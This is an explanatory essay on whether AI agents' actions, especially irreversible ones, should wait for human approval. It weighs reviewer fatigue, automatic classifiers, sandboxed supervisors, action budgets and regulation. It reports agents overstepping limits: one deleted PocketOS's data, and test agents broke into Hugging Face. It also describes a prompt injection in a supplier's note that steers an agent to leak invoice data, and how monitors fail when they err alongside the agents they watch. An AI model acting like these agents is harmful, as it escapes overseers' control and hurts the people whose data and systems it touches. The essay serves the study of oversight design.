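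Anthropic also ran a more direct test, which the software blog Hyrax describes. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their block rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It did equally well late in a session, so the later commands were probably not much harder to judge.

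Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, and testers may take less care than developers guarding their own files. But the decline over a session is worrying even if the overall rate is too low. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes. That is close to Bainbridge's half-hour limit, though that limit applies to a different task, watching for rare events.

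Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habit. They recalled becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under deadline pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of the 105, the software had approved actions automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the file contains.

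Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, traces the problem to the design of the supervisor's job. It argues that supervisors can intervene in time only if they know enough about the system, see enough of its actions and have meaningful control over it. Companies often supply only an approval prompt or a pause button, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. One team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about where US presidents were born, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read.

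A glance at an agent's result may not be enough to decide whether to approve it. In the biology laboratory where the report's fieldwork took place, researchers asked an agent for the average speed of a group of flies. The agent used one fly to represent them all, but its answer happened to fall within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the number would have approved it. The report covers only this one laboratory and does not measure approval rates.

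What a gate achieves therefore depends on the reviewer as well:

> share of harmful actions stopped = share the gate holds × share the reviewer refuses

If reviewers refused harmful actions at the rate of Anthropic's testers, the session-aware gate would have stopped about 4 of the 29. At the rate of Yan's first group, it would have stopped about 17. The simpler rule would have stopped about 11 at that higher rate, so a worse gate with attentive reviewers would have stopped more than the better gate with inattentive ones. These numbers are only illustrative because the studies involved different people and actions.

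### Remedies

One proposal is to ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the existing forms of approval. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, and concludes that developers read plans carefully. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If people rejected each step 3% of the time, independently, they would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time without being any more careful. A plan can also leave out an important detail, such as whether "charge the customer" means charging $240 or $420.

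Approval requests could also be clearer. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. This would help with an opaque command, but Yan's participants still approved about half of the unrequested actions they were asked about, even though they saw plain-language descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved.

Automatic review has the best measured results. Anthropic's classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as its testers did, but it still missed 116 of the 1,053. If people reviewed the missed commands and caught 13.6% of them, the share caught would rise only from 89% to about 90.5%. A classifier also has to let legitimate work through, and Fokou's test shows how much it can block under strict settings.

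An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones, using software to block them before they take effect, and recording how often reviewers notice them. Airports do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A reviewer who caught 40 of 50 planted errors in a working week, at ten a day, would probably have a true detection rate between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. Planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare.

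*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time. A fall in disagreement could mean that the reviewers are tired or that the agent has improved, and planted errors would help to tell which. The paper also proposes rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. These precautions are sensible but have less direct support than automatic review. For example, if attention fades after 50 requests, a reviewer would have to rotate every 25 minutes, and Anthropic's test doesn't show whether a break would restore attention.

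Passi and Singh want organisations to give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Time may be the hardest to provide. Each of the 13 reviewers has to clear 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds, so a reviewer who spends two and a half minutes phoning a plumber about an odd price falls five requests behind.

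## Should irreversible actions always wait for a person?

A company whose reviewers can't keep up could ask them about fewer actions, and hold only those that nobody can undo. The argument for holding every such action starts from Wiener's worry about machines too fast and irrevocable to correct:

1. People can correct an action that is faster than their response only before it starts or after it ends.
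2. Nobody can correct irreversible harm afterwards.
3. Safety from such harm therefore depends on control beforehand.
4. Nobody can be sure enough of a system's purposes and behaviour to rely on them alone.
5. So a person must approve each irreversible action before it happens.

The first four statements are roughly true of today's AI agents. The fifth doesn't follow from them, and in some emergencies obeying it would lead to deaths.

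### Machines that supervise machines

People cannot interrupt an action that ends before they respond, but another machine sometimes can, as the exchange's software did in the 2010 flash crash. AI agents are harder to supervise because the same command can have very different effects depending on where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which programmers use to remove temporary files. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it erases the source code and its history, so someone who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

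Wu and colleagues built a supervisor that saves a snapshot of an AI agent's workspace, runs the agent's command with the network switched off and records what happened. A separate AI model then compares the effects with the user's request, and the software either keeps the changes or restores the snapshot. Of 102 test tasks in which an innocent-looking command hid a deletion or an overwrite, 8 ended in harm with the supervisor, compared with at least 36 under each of six existing systems. The supervisor wrongly blocked one of 102 matching safe tasks.

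This works for changes inside the workspace. The network stays off because nobody can take back a password once it has reached a stranger's computer. An agent whose job is to send payments cannot fully rehearse them this way.

The supervisor also has to be trustworthy. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of 1,000 tasks and the supervisor misses 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, 1 task in 10,000 ends in harm. If whatever misleads the agent always misleads the supervisor too, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar result for large groups of agents built on one AI model, where adding more agents never reduces the risk that comes from the shared model. This is a good reason to build the supervisor from a different model, or from simple rules such as a spending limit.

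### Which harms the rule should cover

The second premise is true by definition if "irreversible" means that nothing can repair a harm or make up for it. In practice, people use the word more broadly. If a company held every action in Waghmare and Sufi's irreversible class for approval, a person would have to approve even birthday greetings, and a refund is enough to make up for many mistaken charges.

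Sunstein (2006) offers a better guide in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An approval gate is such an option, but for a birthday greeting the protection justifies almost no delay.

### Control beforehand without approval

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, formalize the third premise. They prove, within their model, that detecting and reversing harm cannot substitute for preventing it when the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it applies to actions that nobody delays and that finish too quickly to stop.

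Even where the proof applies, it doesn't show that prevention requires human approval. Nagaraj and Lee also consider removing a dangerous capability altogether, which in their model works however capable the AI becomes. An agent whose login credentials don't allow it to delete a storage volume cannot repeat the PocketOS accident, even if nobody is watching. A company should usually try this first, because it takes no reviewer's time. It fails when the agent needs the capability for its job, as a payments agent needs to make payments.

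### How a machine earns trust

Nobody approves an airbag's decision to inflate. Its control unit has one narrow question to answer, and engineers can crash cars in ways that closely resemble real accidents. If a device completes *n* representative trials without a failure, then, with 95% confidence:

> true failure rate < about 3 ÷ n

Showing that a device fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Cars on the road can supply evidence on that scale. Even so, in the 1990s some airbags that worked as designed killed children and small adults in low-speed crashes, because they inflated too forcefully for people sitting close to them.

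An AI agent may also complete millions of tasks, but the formula applies only if those tasks resemble the next one. A new tool, an unusual request or an updated model makes them less similar, and the "make clean" example shows how much can depend on one file. So the fourth premise holds for general-purpose agents but not for some narrow devices. It also depends on the evidence, which could change.

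### When waiting does the harm

Sandberg's point that staying in a dangerous situation can be worse than taking a risk applies to cardiac arrest. Many patients need an electric shock from a defibrillator, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute without treatment. According to St John, an ambulance service in New Zealand, both semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators determine automatically whether the patient needs a shock. The semi-automatic kind then waits for the rescuer to press a button, which gives people time to stand back. In an early comparison of ambulance crews, the fully automatic kind delivered the shock about 28 seconds sooner.

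Human approval is most useful when the person has information the machine lacks. Before pressing the shock button on a defibrillator, a rescuer checks whether anyone is touching the patient, which the machine cannot detect. The rescuer does not check the diagnosis, which most bystanders could not do.

In general, an action should wait for a reviewer when:

> chance that the action is wrong × share of wrong actions the reviewer stops × loss from a wrong action > loss from waiting

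Suppose 1% of a company's large database changes are wrong, and each wrong one loses $1 million. Waiting for a reviewer who stops 60% of the wrong changes, about the rate in Yan's first group, is worth up to $6,000 per change. Waiting for one who stops 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, is worth at most $1,360. If the delay loses $3,000, the change should wait for the first reviewer but not for the second. The formula leaves out good changes that a reviewer wrongly refuses, and counting them would make waiting worth less.

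A human reviewer may add little to an automatic check. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check matters most. A developer who knows which database is live might do better than the testers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

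Designers can also make waiting less disruptive. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that when software holds an action for approval, it should suspend only the steps that depend on it. An agent organising a conference could keep comparing caterers while a non-refundable hall booking awaits approval. The software should recheck the dependent steps before running them, since the situation may have changed.

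Irreversible actions therefore should not always wait for a person. Human approval makes sense for an action that could do serious and irreparable harm and can safely wait, provided the reviewer can catch mistakes that automatic checks miss.

### Small steps that add up

Even this narrower rule can fail if every step looks reversible. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that harm can build up through many decisions without any single event revealing the process.

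Suppose a toy shop has $120,000 in the bank and owes its staff $70,000 at the end of the week. Its AI agent buys stock in orders of $500. The shop can cancel any order free of charge within 24 hours, but each cancellation takes a 15-minute phone call. One morning a faulty sales forecast leads the agent to place 200 orders in ten minutes. An employee notices immediately and spends the whole eight-hour day on the phone:

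> orders cancelled = 8 hours × 4 per hour = 32
>
> money left = $120,000 − (168 × $500) = $36,000

The shop can't pay its staff. It could have reversed any one of the orders, but the agent placed all 200 too quickly for the employee to cancel them in time, which made the loss irreversible. If the agent had placed one order an hour, the employee could easily have cancelled each day's 24 orders. A reviewer who saw the orders one at a time would have had little reason to refuse any of them.

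Whether software detects this depends on how it combines the steps. *POLAR* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a single irreversible step reduces the whole score to zero. That makes sense when one step is dangerous, but it doesn't account for the combined effect of many steps. If each of the shop's orders scores 0.9 out of 1, then 200 of them together also score 0.9.

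Limiting the total across steps works better here. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action has a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must pause until a person renews its permission once the total reaches a limit. If each of the shop's orders scored 0.1 and the limit were 5, the agent would stop after 50 orders, or $25,000. The shop could then pay its staff even if it cancelled none of the orders.

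A group of agents needs a shared limit as well as individual ones. In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, but the group's total is capped at 25, so they cannot all use their full budgets. Sahoo does not test the scheme on working agents, and the result depends heavily on who chooses the scores and how.

A budget still misses steps that are harmful only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but if the agent sends it,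 nobody can undo the disclosure.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests like this one alongside simpler violations and legitimate requests. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. Those with an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 32.5% when the screen also showed the user's original instruction, the exact action and a full log. It was 24.2% when the screen connected the relevant steps in one statement, for example by saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

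The better-informed volunteers were more accurate but slower. The median decision took 33 seconds with the combined statement and 16 with the ordinary prompt. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the combined statement. In a separate test with one agent, software that traced where each file's contents came from and blocked suspect actions itself cut the share of runs ending in an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5%. This suggests that software should do the tracing, even where a person makes the final decision.

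### Why competitors remove the pause

A company may accept all this and still remove its approval gates because its rivals have removed theirs. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar services run by AI agents, and each earns $10 million a year while both keep their gates. A firm that removes its gates wins $3 million of business from a rival that keeps them. Removing the gates also leads to accidents, which cost the firm an average of $2 million a year and cost its rival another $2 million because customers lose trust in both. The table gives yearly earnings in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

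| | B keeps the pause | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pause** | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| **A removes it** | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 million more by removing the pause, and the same is true for B. So both remove it and earn $6 million instead of $10 million.

A shared rule changes the outcome if breaking it costs more than that $1 million. If inspectors catch one offender in four each year, the fine has to exceed $4 million. Making each firm pay for the $2 million of damage it does to the other would also work. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, connected firms spend too little on preventing cyberattacks, and the shortfall grows the further an incident can spread. No rule would be needed to protect the rival if accidents hurt only the firm that caused them and cost it more than the business it gained.

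The firms might also keep the pause without a regulator. Each would give up a one-off gain of $1 million to avoid losing $4 million in every later year, as long as it could see whether the other had kept the pause. Customers and rivals usually can't see this. Knowing more about competitors does not always help. Sandberg cites a model of teams racing to build the first transformative AI, where safety work slows them down. In that model, public information about rivals' progress increases the danger. Information about rivals' precautions would be more useful.

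There is some evidence of pressure to reduce human oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be costly and can undermine agents' main selling point, that they work by themselves. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Its business customers who use automatic review submit about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the keenest developers adopted it first.

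A rule requiring a pause can do harm if removing the pause brings real gains. If each firm without a pause produced an extra $5 million of output, both firms would earn $11 million when neither had one. The rule would then make both poorer, and only preventing harm to people not included in the table could justify it.

Inspectors also have to check more than whether a firm has an approval button, because the firm can hurry its reviewers until they press it every time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that tests of oversight should measure how well people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers. A rule based on such tests would be harder to satisfy with a button alone. The SEC's order checks bind every broker with direct market access, which shows that common rules are feasible within one country, but rival armed forces have no common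 regulator.

### Bans, graduated control and automated policy

The strictest current proposals would prohibit some systems outright. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They warn that actions that seem safe individually can cause harm in combination. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. Like Petrov's false alarm, this is good evidence for keeping people involved in decisions when they have time and a second source to check. It is weaker evidence for doing so when an agent works in a sealed copy of a project, and Mitchell and colleagues might not count such an agent as fully autonomous.

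Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. They reject setting a date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because they think some of their arguments will always hold. But an argument that systems haven't been shown to be reliable could stop holding if the evidence improved, so a permanent ban needs a different basis, such as the view that a person should always answer for certain decisions.

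Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large swarms of agents because people can follow perhaps fewer than ten at once. He cites a test of 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 of which went on to break into Hugging Face. But he also describes a swarm of about 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which a strict cap would have prevented. The number of agents is a poor guide to irreversible harm, since a single agent deleted PocketOS's data. A cap would make more sense for agents that can act on outside systems than for agents confined to a mathematical problem.

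TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports the view that human approval is not always advisable for companies about to run thousands of agents. Anthropic has acted on a similar view by making automatic review the default for most Claude Code users. The classifier should never approve some types of action, such as sending secrets to outsiders. People then control the agents mainly by writing the policy. This avoids relying on tired reviewers, but a mistake in the policy can affect every agent that follows it.

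*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a position between these. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers could relax the requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, but it is difficult to decide how much reliability to require. An agent that has made 3,000 payments without a mistake has shown, at best, that it gets fewer than about one in 1,000 wrong, and developers may have to restart the count after updating its model.
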